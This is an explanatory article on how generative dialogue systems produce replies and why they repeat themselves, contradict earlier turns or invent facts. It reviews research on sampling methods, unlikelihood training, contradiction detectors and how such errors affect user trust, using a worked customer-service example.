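# Repetition, Contradiction and Invented Facts in Dialogue Systems: How They Affect Trust and When Users Tolerate Them

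## How dialogue systems generate replies and what counts as an error

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Shops and airlines use these programs to handle customers' questions, campaigners and researchers use them to persuade people to support a cause, and a large share of the public now chats with general-purpose ones like ChatGPT. Older systems chose their replies from sentences a programmer had written. Current ones generate each reply afresh, which makes them far more flexible but can also lead to three mistakes: repeating what has already been said in the conversation, contradicting it, and inventing facts. Researchers care about these mistakes mainly because they may affect the user's trust and the outcome of the conversation. Much of that effect depends on whether the user notices the mistakes.

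### From templates to next-word prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the design that dominated commercial dialogue systems for over thirty years. These systems fill in a frame, which is a form with blank slots. A flight-booking system has slots for the departure city, the destination and the date, and a programmer has written a question for each, such as "Where are you going?". The program asks these questions until every slot has a value, then searches a database and puts the result into another prewritten sentence. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, was simpler. Jurafsky and Martin quote one of its rules, which turns "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you".

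Template systems make many mistakes, such as recognizing "Boston" as "Baltimore" or entering a 10:30 appointment at 11:30. But their sentences are all written in advance, except for the slot values, so they cannot promise a refund unless someone wrote a sentence promising one.

A dialogue generator has no such stock. It is a neural network that writes each reply word by word from the conversation so far, and today that network is nearly always a large language model. For any stretch of text, the network computes p(next word | text), a probability for every word that could follow. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e to each score and divides each result by their sum,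 which yields 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. It then selects a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the network produces a special stop marker. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

In a conversation, the text that goes in is the dialogue history: everything the user and the system have said earlier in the same conversation. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) defines it as the sequence H = (U₀, R₀, U₁, R₁, …, Uₜ), where each U is a message from the user, each R a reply, and Uₜ the message that now needs an answer. The probability of a whole reply of n words is then a product:

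p(reply | H) = p(w₁ | H) × p(w₂ | H, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | H, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each word depends on the conversation history and on the words already generated in the reply. The system prompt, an instruction from the operator that the user does not normally see, comes before both. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the conversation does not change the network itself. Information from the conversation exists only in the text of the history and is gone when the conversation ends.

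Systems for bookings and similar tasks often add intermediate steps. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data* describes a design in which the model first writes the user's constraints in compact form, for instance "Restaurant {food = Italian, area = center}", next chooses an action using database results, and then words the reply. This design still uses the slots of older systems, but the network fills them by the same next-word prediction, so a wrong value at the start can carry through to the reply.

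The reply also depends on how the program picks each word from the probabilities. Always picking the most likely word gives generic and often repetitive text. Picking words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, lets in odd words often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual compromise is to divide every score by a setting called temperature before computing the probabilities. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Unless the temperature is close to zero, the same question can get different answers on different occasions.

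Nothing in this loop checks the finished sentence against the earlier turns or against the facts. Having the history in the input makes a consistent reply likely, and the many true statements in the training text make a true reply likely, but the basic mechanism offers no other protection. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) likewise explains that the model predicts probable next words, and that its output is accurate only to the extent that good prediction makes it so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a student guessing when unsure in a hard exam.

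### One conversation with all three errors

Suppose a customer, Maria, tells an online shop's chat assistant that the kettle from order 4471 arrived with a cracked lid. The assistant apologises and asks for her order number, so she types it again. It then tells her that a replacement will arrive on Thursday and that delivery is free. When Maria asks whether she has to send the broken kettle back, the assistant says no and adds that the £6 delivery charge for the replacement will appear on her next statement. Finally, she asks what happens if the new lid cracks too, and the assistant says the shop's guarantee covers breakage for five years. The guarantee actually runs for one year and excludes breakage.

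| Error | Definition | In Maria's conversation | What a reader must know to spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Saying again what was already said, or asking again for what the user has already given | The request for the order number | The conversation alone |
| Contradiction | A reply that cannot be true together with something in the dialogue history, without an acknowledged correction | Free delivery, then a £6 charge | The conversation alone |
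| Invented fact, or hallucination | A statement presented as true that is false or that nothing available to the system supports | The five-year guarantee | The shop's actual terms |

Anyone reading the transcript can spot the repeated question and the contradiction about the delivery charge. The false statement about the guarantee is consistent with the rest of the conversation, so a reader can only detect it by checking the shop's terms. Maria does not have those terms in front of her, and she asked because she did not know the answer. Because users often ask about things they don't know, the person most affected by an invented fact is often badly placed to notice it.

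Detecting a contradiction requires the whole conversation, including the user's messages. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a collection of Chinese conversations for testing contradiction detectors, includes two examples. In one, a user asks a chatbot whether it likes noodles. The chatbot replies that it loves rice and, when pressed, says "I dislike". These replies are consistent because the dislike refers to noodles, though they seem to conflict when read without the user's messages. In the other, the chatbot first answers "Dogs, cats" and later names cats as the animal it dislikes. This is a contradiction, but readers can recognize it only if they know that the user had first asked which animals the chatbot liked.

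### Conflict with the conversation and conflict with the facts

Researchers commonly call a conflict with the conversation *intrinsic* and a conflict with something outside it *extrinsic*, though they disagree about what counts as outside. Zheng and colleagues count external information, such as facts about the world or a written profile of the speaker. In *HalluLens*, a test of how often language models hallucinate, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "extrinsic" for output that does not fit the model's training data. They treat output that is simply false as a separate problem, which they call factuality.

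Bang and colleagues give two examples about the Summer Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest games and answers Tokyo, 2021. That answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the model's training data. In the second, a model receives a document that says the 2024 games took place on Mars and is asked where the document says they were held. It answers Paris. Bang and colleagues count this as a hallucination, although it is true, because it conflicts with the document.

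*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition of hallucination has shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and notes that the choice of definition affects what a test measures. Two published hallucination rates can therefore count different things. One may include a model's contradictions of its own earlier replies, while another may leave out outdated facts. For questions about users, the broad definition in the table is more practical, because a customer who turns up on a shop's new closing day has wasted a trip whether the opening hours were outdated or made up.

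The two kinds of conflict also overlap. Maria's delivery cannot be both free and £6, so at least one of those replies misstates the shop's terms, but it is impossible to tell which from the transcript. Consistency, however, is not a sign of truth. If the assistant had confirmed the five-year guarantee three times, its replies would have been consistent but wrong each time.

### Borderline cases

Repeating information is often good practice. In a phone call that Jurafsky and Martin analyse, a client tells a human travel agent "I need to travel in May", and the agent asks "And, what day in May did you want to travel?". Repeating "in May" shows the client that the agent understood, which linguists call grounding. Designers of speech systems use the same technique. A program may ask for explicit confirmation ("Is that correct?") when its confidence in what it heard is fairly low, repeat the value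 in its next question when confidence is higher, and skip confirmation when confidence is very high. Repetition is an error when it serves no such purpose, as with Maria's order number, which the assistant already had in writing. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Confirmation takes time even when it helps, and a reminder about a return deadline may help one customer but irritate another who read it the first time.

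An honest correction deliberately contradicts an earlier statement, but it does not add an error. If the assistant had written "I told you delivery was free, but that was wrong. It costs £6", Maria would know which statement to believe, and only the first would count as an error. A system does not contradict itself when it follows a user's change of plans. The client in the travel call first plans to fly home on Friday the 15th and then considers staying until Sunday. An agent who kept offering Friday flights would be making a mistake.

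A joke is false but isn't presented as true. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that whether text counts as a hallucination can depend on the task and on the expected scope of the output. A chatbot that says it loves rice has never eaten any, but in idle chat probably few people would feel deceived. But if a customer service chatbot with no connection to any warehouse says "I've just spoken to the warehouse", it has invented a fact that the customer may act on.

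### Trust, reliance, tolerance and task outcome

Trust is the user's belief that the system is able, honest and well-meaning enough to depend on. Reliance is acting on the system's replies, whether or not the user reports trusting it. Tolerance is how much error a user accepts before giving the system a lower rating, leaving, or refusing to go along with it. The task outcome is the result the conversation was meant to produce, such as a solved problem, a donation or a changed opinion.

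These measures can conflict, so they don't form a single scale from happy users to unhappy ones. Maria may give the chat one star because of the repeated question, but stay to the end because the shop has no phone line, and get her kettle. Her rating would suggest low tolerance, but her staying would suggest high tolerance. Another customer might believe the five-year guarantee, leave a glowing review and learn in the second year that the guarantee was false. A finding about "tolerance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted ratings, departures or refusals.

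Some direct evidence shows that users can rely on a system without trusting it much. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent, and used AI heavily while doubting its accuracy. One who called AI terrible at maths added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The interviews show that this pattern exists, but eight are too few to show how common it is. Similarly, *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct link between students' trust in a chatbot and their intention to use it. The link was only indirect, as students who trusted the chatbot more also tended to find it more useful and easier to use.

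A third result, on persuasion, comes from *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), in which participants made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking to an AI. With every version of the AI tested, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants moved from approval to rejection. When the analysis controlled for initial stance, trust in the AI's competence was the only form of trust that predicted the final decision. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04), so trust alone would have predicted the decisions poorly.

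Trust is also hard to measure from chat logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, stresses that logs record what users type next but show little about their private beliefs and later decisions. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that looking things up takes so little effort in everyday chatbot use that people may do it out of routine, whatever their level of trust. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to interpret every follow-up question as a loss of confidence.

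### Who wants what from whom

For understanding the effects of errors, it is more useful to group dialogue systems by the interests involved than by how they work or whether they carry out a fixed task, which is how textbooks usually sort them.

In a customer-service dialogue, the user seeks information or an action from an organisation. Maria, who wants a kettle, knows what success would look like and would lose something by leaving, so she has a reason to tolerate a clumsy exchange as long as it seems to be making progress. She also suffers the consequences if an answer is false.

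In a persuasion dialogue, the system is meant to change the user's opinion or behaviour on behalf of whoever runs it. The operator wants, for example, a donation, a vaccination or a vote, while the user may have had no goal and can usually leave without losing anything. Researchers measure task success here by whether the user moved in the intended direction, which may or may not be good for the user. An invented fact that would ruin a booking can therefore help persuade the user, as long as nobody notices it.

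In open chat, neither the user nor the operator has a specific goal such as a booking or a pledge. The user wants company, amusement or a conversation that wanders, and the operator mostly wants the user to come back. Open chat is therefore judged mostly on the quality of the conversation.

Real conversations move between these types. When a customer opens a chat to cancel a subscription, the conversation begins as customer service and becomes a persuasion dialogue as soon as the assistant starts offering reasons to stay.

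## Repeating what has already been said

Dialogue systems repeat themselves in three ways. A system can get stuck in a loop, producing the same phrase until the reply reaches a length limit. It can use the same sentence in several turns, even though each reply would be fine on its own. Or it can ask for something the user has already given, as Maria's assistant did with her order number. Loops and repeated sentences mostly come from how the network learns and how the program selects words. Re-asking is better understood as a failure to keep or use a record of what the user said.

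### Why the likeliest words repeat

During training, the network predicts each word of a large body of real text. The training program computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next, and adjusts the network to reduce this loss. The network's probabilities therefore come to match how often words follow one another in the training text. This is a sensible aim, but it causes problems if the program then always selects the most likely word.

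Suppose 100 people in the training conversations mention a hobby. Five get the reply "That sounds like fun", and the other 95 each get a unique reply. A network that matched these figures would give the stock reply a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.01. A program that always picks the most probable reply would say "That sounds like fun" to everyone who mentions a hobby, although people said it only 5 per cent of the time.

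Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured the bias towards repetition in a network trained on Wikipedia articles. The network's top choice for the next word had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, while the real next word had appeared there 49 per cent of the time. When the network always picked its top choice, 44 per cent of the four-word sequences it produced were repeats, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text.

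When a network repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, because its output becomes part of its input. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, tested this by feeding a network many copies of the same sentence. They compared, for instance, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of its words, even when the "sentence" was a string of random words. The probabilities rose with almost every further copy until they levelled off. They levelled off sooner for sentences that were more likely to begin with, so the stock sentences a program tends to pick are also the most prone to looping.

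Modest increases in the probability of each word can make a whole sentence much more probable. In a hypothetical eight-word sentence where each word has a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. If repetition raises each word's probability to 0.95, the sentence's probability rises to about 0.66. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the network generated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then kept repeating it.

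Researchers disagree about the root cause. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, argue that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text regularly includes less likely words, and text made only of likely words won't resemble it however large the network is. Welleck and colleagues blame the loss, which rewards good probabilities across the whole vocabulary, although a program that picks the most likely word depends only on the top of the ranking. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, blame the data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output, and they greatly reduced loops by making the network ignore some repeated words during training. They also argue that earlier remedies worked because those remedies also penalised repetition in the training data.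 These explanations are compatible, since a loss can only teach a network to copy repetition that the data contain.

### Sampling methods

The simplest remedy is to stop always picking the most likely word. Raising the temperature helps, and so do two methods that discard unlikely words and pick at random among the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of words whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

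In the earlier toy example, "all" had a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps "all" and "the". Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 also keeps "your", because the first two add up to only 0.77. It then rescales the three probabilities to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 and draws one word. The set shrinks when one word is nearly certain and grows when many would fit, while a fixed k will be too large in some places and too small in others.

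Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| How the program picks words | Passages that end in a loop |
|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 73.66% |
| Beam search (tracks 16 partial texts and returns the most probable) | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
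| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% |
| At random from all words | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

Picking at random from all words produced the fewest loops but also incoherent text, including a report about an apparently new species of bird called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling came close to the human rate of repetition and produced less nonsense.

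### Loops in recent models

Ordinary chat models now loop much less. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. Looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37 per cent.

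Their most informative comparison is between a small "student" model and the larger "teacher" whose output it was trained on, a common way to develop models. The student looped in 30 per cent of its responses and the teacher in only 4 per cent. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so imperfect learning must cause much of the looping, and human language can't explain all of it.

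Pipis and colleagues also show how imperfect learning can cause loops. Suppose the training data take a useful next step 70 per cent of the time and restate a known fact 30 per cent of the time. If the student model can't distinguish the useful step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each 0.14. Restating the fact still has a probability of 0.3, so it becomes the most likely choice, even though the useful step was more common in the data. In general, with n indistinguishable steps and a probability p of restating, each step gets (1 − p)/n, so harder problems should cause more looping. This was true of most models. One small model looped on 51 per cent of hard problems and 13 per cent of easy ones.

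Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the student models' responses were still longer than the teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. The models they tested were small and open. Many chat services hide the model's reasoning, so a user might experience such a loop as a long wait.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines voice systems that listen and speak at the same time, and tracks repetition, silence and gibberish as failures. It counts repetition as starting at the first of two consecutive 32-word stretches in which at least 30 per cent of the four-word sequences are duplicates. At that level the same phrase occurs three times within one stretch, so an ordinary restatement doesn't count.

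### Penalising repeats during training

Sampling leaves the network's probabilities as they are. Welleck and colleagues tried to correct them with unlikelihood training, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(correct word) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over a set of unwanted words c, and α sets the weight of the penalty. An unwanted word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1, so training pushes hardest against repeats to which the network gives a high probability. In one version, the unwanted words are all the words in the preceding text except the correct next word. In another, the network first generates a continuation, and the penalty applies to words in it that are part of a repeated sequence.

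Together, the two versions cut repeated four-word sequences from 44.2 to 5.8 per cent when the program always picked the most likely word. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. With beam search, crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the ordinary model's in 82 per cent of comparisons. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the new model's text in only 59 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Sampling therefore gave much of the benefit without any retraining.

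Dialogue makes the trade-off harder, because a good reply often has to reuse words from the conversation. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used separate penalties for copying from the context and for repeating within a reply. On casual chat, using both penalties cut copying by 69 per cent and internal repeats by 89 per cent, with almost no change in perplexity. On conversations about encyclopedia articles, the copying penalty alone cut copying by nearly half but raised internal repeats from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent. The replies also had slightly less in common with what people had written, and people themselves copied at a rate of 16 per cent. A customer-service system has even more reason to copy, since it must get order numbers, names and dates exactly right.

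Xu and colleagues therefore penalized the repetition of whole sentences. They trained the network on artificial text that repeats one sentence, teaching it to give each new copy a lower probability than the last. This method still allows names and set phrases to recur.

### The same sentence in later turns

A repeated sentence only becomes visible over several turns, so researchers who rate single replies miss it. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers held six-turn conversations with 28 versions of a chatbot and then rated it. More than 100 people rated each version. With beam search, 46.85 per cent of the word pairs in the chatbot's replies had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with 4.65 per cent in human conversations. See and colleagues reduced the chatbot's figure to 0.73 per cent without retraining, by lowering the score of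 any word that would repeat an earlier pair and barring the chatbot from reusing content words.

Ratings improved on every aspect measured. Enjoyment rose from 2.35 to 2.89 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.31 for human partners. The rating for seeming human rose from 1.81 to 2.50, still far below the 3.40 that people received.

At their weaker settings, enjoyment was 2.56 when 19.7 per cent of word pairs were repeats and 2.91 when 4.6 per cent were, about the human rate. Removing repeated pairs entirely raised it only to 2.96. This suggests that the raters disliked abnormal amounts of repetition but had little objection to the normal amount. However, suppressing repeated pairs such as "do you" also cut the share of replies with a question from 81 to 50 per cent, which may explain some of the improvement. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used a small network that predates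 large language models, and it measured enjoyment of open chat, not trust or reliance.

One way to detect this form is to count repeated word pairs. Another is the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words across both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) used it in *Refine and Imitate* to filter out repeats in a donation chatbot. They treated a candidate sentence as a repeat if it scored at least 0.5 against any earlier sentence.

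"Would you like to donate to the charity" and "Would you like to make a donation" share four words ("would", "you", "like" and "to") out of ten distinct words in total, so the score is 4/10 = 0.4. The filter lets the second question through, although any user would recognise it as a repeat. It can also make the opposite mistake. "Your refund has been approved" and "Your refund has been refused" share four of six distinct words, which gives 0.67, so the filter would treat a contradiction as a repeat.

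Shi and colleagues also tried comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, but found word overlap more effective because their chatbot mostly repeated itself word for word. That reason applies less to current models, which rephrase easily. Shi and colleagues also allowed the chatbot to repeat a question the user hadn't answered yet, or a statement the user had asked for again. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, similarly allows an agent to read a detail back once for confirmation and to give one recap at the end, but flags other restatements that the user didn't request.

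*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) counts a sentence as reused if its embedding has a similarity above 0.8 to that of any sentence from an earlier turn. According to the paper, such measures drift upwards as a conversation grows, simply because there is more earlier text to match. A rising score therefore shows a problem only if it rises faster than a comparable system's score.

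Even embeddings miss some repetition, such as when a chatbot validates the user's feelings in every turn but words it differently each time. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) labelled the tactics in 322 emotional-support conversations between people and language models, and found that the models relied on a narrow set of tactics and reused them from turn to turn more than human supporters did. The models tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

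Two papers offer reasons why newer models might restate themselves. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models received their instructions piece by piece. They answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those first attempts when the missing details arrived, so their answers became longer and less accurate. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well and tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. If a model draws an answer twice from the same probabilities q, the chance of getting the same one is Σ q(y)². This is 0.25 for four equally likely answers, but 0.82 for two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A customer who writes "that didn't work" could well receive the same fix again. The calculation assumes that the model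 ignores the earlier turns. A model must use the dialogue history to overcome this tendency to repeat itself.

### Asking again for what the user has given

A dialogue system may repeat a question because it has no record of the answer. It may have cut off the start of a long conversation, or never saved the answer in the right slot. The record can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues' chatbot kept a profile of each user with entries such as "want_to_donate: No", but the classifiers that filled it in scored only 0.62 and 0.66 out of 1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure.

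Current models often fail to use an answer that is already in their input. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) had models score how worthwhile it would be to pursue various hypotheses about a user. One model, when told to consider repetition, gave hypotheses close to already confirmed information an average score of 0.26 with the conversation history and 0.82 without it. When the prompt didn't mention repetition, the average with the history was 0.89. Another model hardly lowered its scores even with the instruction. Supplying the history is therefore not enough, but a sentence in the prompt can make a large difference for some models.

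*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53 per cent concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24 per cent concerned one the user had left out. The 53 per cent figure probably overstates the problem, because it appears to include confirmations, and some of the simulated users had asked to review the work before the agent acted. Benchmarks also classify such questions differently. *LHAW* (2026), for example, has separate labels for asking the same thing several times and for asking about something the task clearly states, though its definitions overlap.

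Agents may ask few questions even when a high share of them are needless. In *EA-Bench*, Wan, Xu and Zhao (2026) gave nine current models office tasks with complete instructions and with instructions that had gaps, distractions or conflicts. They counted every fact an agent requested from a simulated user and subtracted the minimum the task required. On the easier tasks, agents requested almost nothing when the instructions were complete and an average of about 1.4 facts when they were not. In failed attempts, each model requested fewer facts on average than it needed. When the instructions were flawed, 22.7 per cent of the successful results on the easier tasks relied on unsupported assumptions, such as a guess at what the user wanted. Discouraging all questions to prevent re-asking may therefore make an agent guess more.

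## Contradicting the conversation

An assistant that guesses a detail instead of asking for it can contradict the user, who knows the real detail and may already have mentioned it. It can also contradict its own earlier replies, as Maria's assistant did when it added £6 to a delivery it had called free. Early research dealt with small chatbots that gave conflicting accounts of themselves. Research on large language models looks more at answers that drop something the user said, or that change as soon as the user objects.

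### Kinds of contradiction

Before building CDConv, Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and contained roughly one contradiction each. They sorted the contradictions by what the reply conflicted with.

| The reply conflicts with | Example from CDConv | Share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | Asked whether it has children, the chatbot answers "No, I only have a daughter" | 16% |
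| The chatbot's own earlier words | It says that it is in Beijing, then that it is in Shanghai | 54%, together with the next row |
| What the user said | The user mentions that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn. Asked which season they bloom in, the chatbot doesn't know | (see above) |
| The chatbot's role in the conversation | It asks which school year the user is in, then answers the question itself | 18% |

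Most of the remaining cases conflicted with the time of the chat or with outside facts, such as when the iPhone came out.

The chrysanthemum reply is only loosely a contradiction. Someone who had never heard the answer could truthfully say "I don't know", but the user had just supplied it. In the last example, the chatbot says it is in the third year of junior high and asks "and you?". The user types only "Emm", and the chatbot answers its own question as if it were the user, saying it is older and in the third year of senior high. This may happen because a dialogue generator continues a text, and a question is usually followed by an answer, no matter whose turn it is.

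Because contradictions are rare in ordinary chat, Zheng and colleagues provoked them. They gave a chatbot a message written by a person, had a program construct a follow-up message, and asked annotators to judge the second reply. This produced 12,000 two-turn conversations. The chatbots' mistakes depended heavily on the follow-up. Very short messages caused role confusion in 27 per cent of PLATO's replies and 14 per cent of EVA's. Questions of the form "Do you know…?" about something the user had just said caused conflicts with the history in 43 per cent of PLATO's replies and 62 per cent of EVA's. Rephrasing the first question caused such conflicts in 21 per cent of PLATO's replies and 24 per cent of EVA's. Because the follow-ups were designed to provoke mistakes, these rates are a poor guide to how often the chatbots would fail in normal use, though it is not unusual for a customer to type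 "ok" or ask the same thing in other words.

### Detecting contradictions automatically

Contradiction detectors grew out of a task called natural language inference, in which a program decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Dialogue NLI, a 2019 dataset, applied the task to chat by pairing lines of conversation with short descriptions of the speaker, so it mostly covered personal facts. Li, Roller and colleagues used the dataset to extend their unlikelihood training from repetition to contradiction, but they reported only perplexity, not the number of contradictions in generated replies.

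Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, built a broader dataset, DECODE. They gave crowdworkers the beginning of a conversation between two people and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said, and to mark the earlier messages involved. Each worker first had to pass a five-conversation test and could write at most 20 examples, which kept any one person's habits from dominating the data. This produced 17,713 contradictory conversations. For the validation and test sets, Nie and colleagues kept only the 4,121 on which three further annotators all agreed, and added an equal number of conversations without a contradiction.

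They then trained classifiers in two ways. The first kind reads the whole history as one text, followed by the last message. The second compares the last message, uₙ, with each earlier message uᵢ from the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

P(contradiction) = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), over all earlier messages uᵢ by that speaker

Here f is the classifier's estimate of the probability that two messages conflict. Suppose the classifier gives 0.02 for the £6 charge in Maria's chat and the request for her order number, and 0.95 for the charge and the promise of free delivery. The maximum, 0.95, is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the program flags the reply and can show the promise as evidence.

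| Test set | Accuracy when reading the whole text | Accuracy when comparing message by message |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Real conversations with chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Written by people, with the contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-text classifier did better in the first row, but the third row suggests that this advantage was partly spurious. With the contradicted messages removed, the right answer was always "no contradiction", yet the whole-text classifier still reported a contradiction about two times in three. It had evidently learned to recognise how crowdworkers write when they contradict themselves on purpose, which did not carry over to chatbots because they don't write that way. When trained on Dialogue NLI instead, the message-by-message classifier reached 76.5 per cent on the first test and 75.3 per cent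 on the second, so better data helped as well.

Even 85 per cent accuracy is much less useful than it sounds, because half of the chatbot conversations in the test end in a contradiction. In the raw logs, only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictory, about one in 23. The best detector found 74 per cent of these, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct, so it caught about 280 real contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms. Its mean score was more dependable for comparing whole chatbots. Nie and colleagues reported that this score correlated at 0.81 with the contradiction rate that people had found.

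A detector can also improve replies before the user sees them. The generator produces several candidates, and the program ranks those that look contradictory lower. Nie and colleagues tested this with BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. Half of the test conversations had originally ended in a contradiction. With top-k sampling, re-ranking cut contradictions from 31.8 to 25.6 per cent according to human judges. By the detector's own count, the rate fell from 29.0 to 1.1 per cent, so grading replies with the classifier that chose them is misleading. With beam search, the rate according to human judges fell from 38.3 to 32.0 per cent. The beam search candidates were often rewordings of one another, so if the first was contradictory, the rest usually were too.

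Message-by-message comparison leaves out what the other person said. It therefore can't catch a chatbot that contradicts the user, and it can misread a short answer whose meaning depends on the question, like the "Dogs, cats" reply in CDConv. The donation chatbot built by Shi and colleagues compares candidate replies with a stored profile instead. Replacing the classifier with a large language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-4o assessed factual accuracy well but had difficulty assessing self-contradiction.

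### When the user changes a request

The blind spot matters most when the user changes their mind. Suppose the assistant has told Maria that the replacement kettle will arrive on Thursday and that she can return the broken one at the York shop. She replies that she will be away on Thursday and asks for Saturday instead. The assistant then makes three statements.

| Statement | Earlier statement | Verdict |
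|---|---|---|
| The kettle will arrive on Saturday | It will arrive on Thursday | Legitimate update, because Maria asked for it |
| You can return the old one in Leeds | You can return it in York | No conflict, because both can be true |
| Please be at home on Thursday to receive the kettle | It will arrive on Saturday | Contradiction, because nobody changed the day back |

A detector that compares only the assistant's own messages would probably flag the first statement as well as the third. "Thursday" and "Saturday" conflict as delivery days for the same parcel, and the comparison leaves out Maria's request, which explains the change. If a program blocked every reply that the detector flagged, the assistant could never confirm a new date.

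To get all three right, a checker needs a record of what is currently true. When Maria asks for Saturday and the assistant agrees, the delivery day changes from Thursday to Saturday, and later statements have to match the new day. The checker also has to distinguish details that can have only one value, such as a parcel's delivery day, from those that can have several, such as the places where a shop accepts returns.

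Shil and Samui built a checker along these lines. A language model turns each reply into short claims, such as "replacement – arrives – Saturday", and marks each as exclusive (only one value can hold) or additive (several values can coexist). It also marks each claim as a statement, advice or a hypothetical. The program only compares claims of the same type, so it doesn't treat "It would cost £6 if you chose express" as contradicting "delivery is free". Another filter is meant to avoid penalising legitimate revisions. The checker still depends on the language model extracting the claims correctly.

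Even with a perfect record of the conversation, it can be unclear whether two statements conflict. If the assistant says that Saturday delivery costs £6, it may be contradicting its earlier promise of free delivery, or the promise may only have covered Thursday. The assistant can settle this by pointing out the difference unprompted. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this standard in *RankJudge*, which tests how well language models judge conversations. They count it as a flaw if a later reply changes a qualifier on an earlier correct claim without saying so, and as good behaviour if the system openly flags a real change of position.

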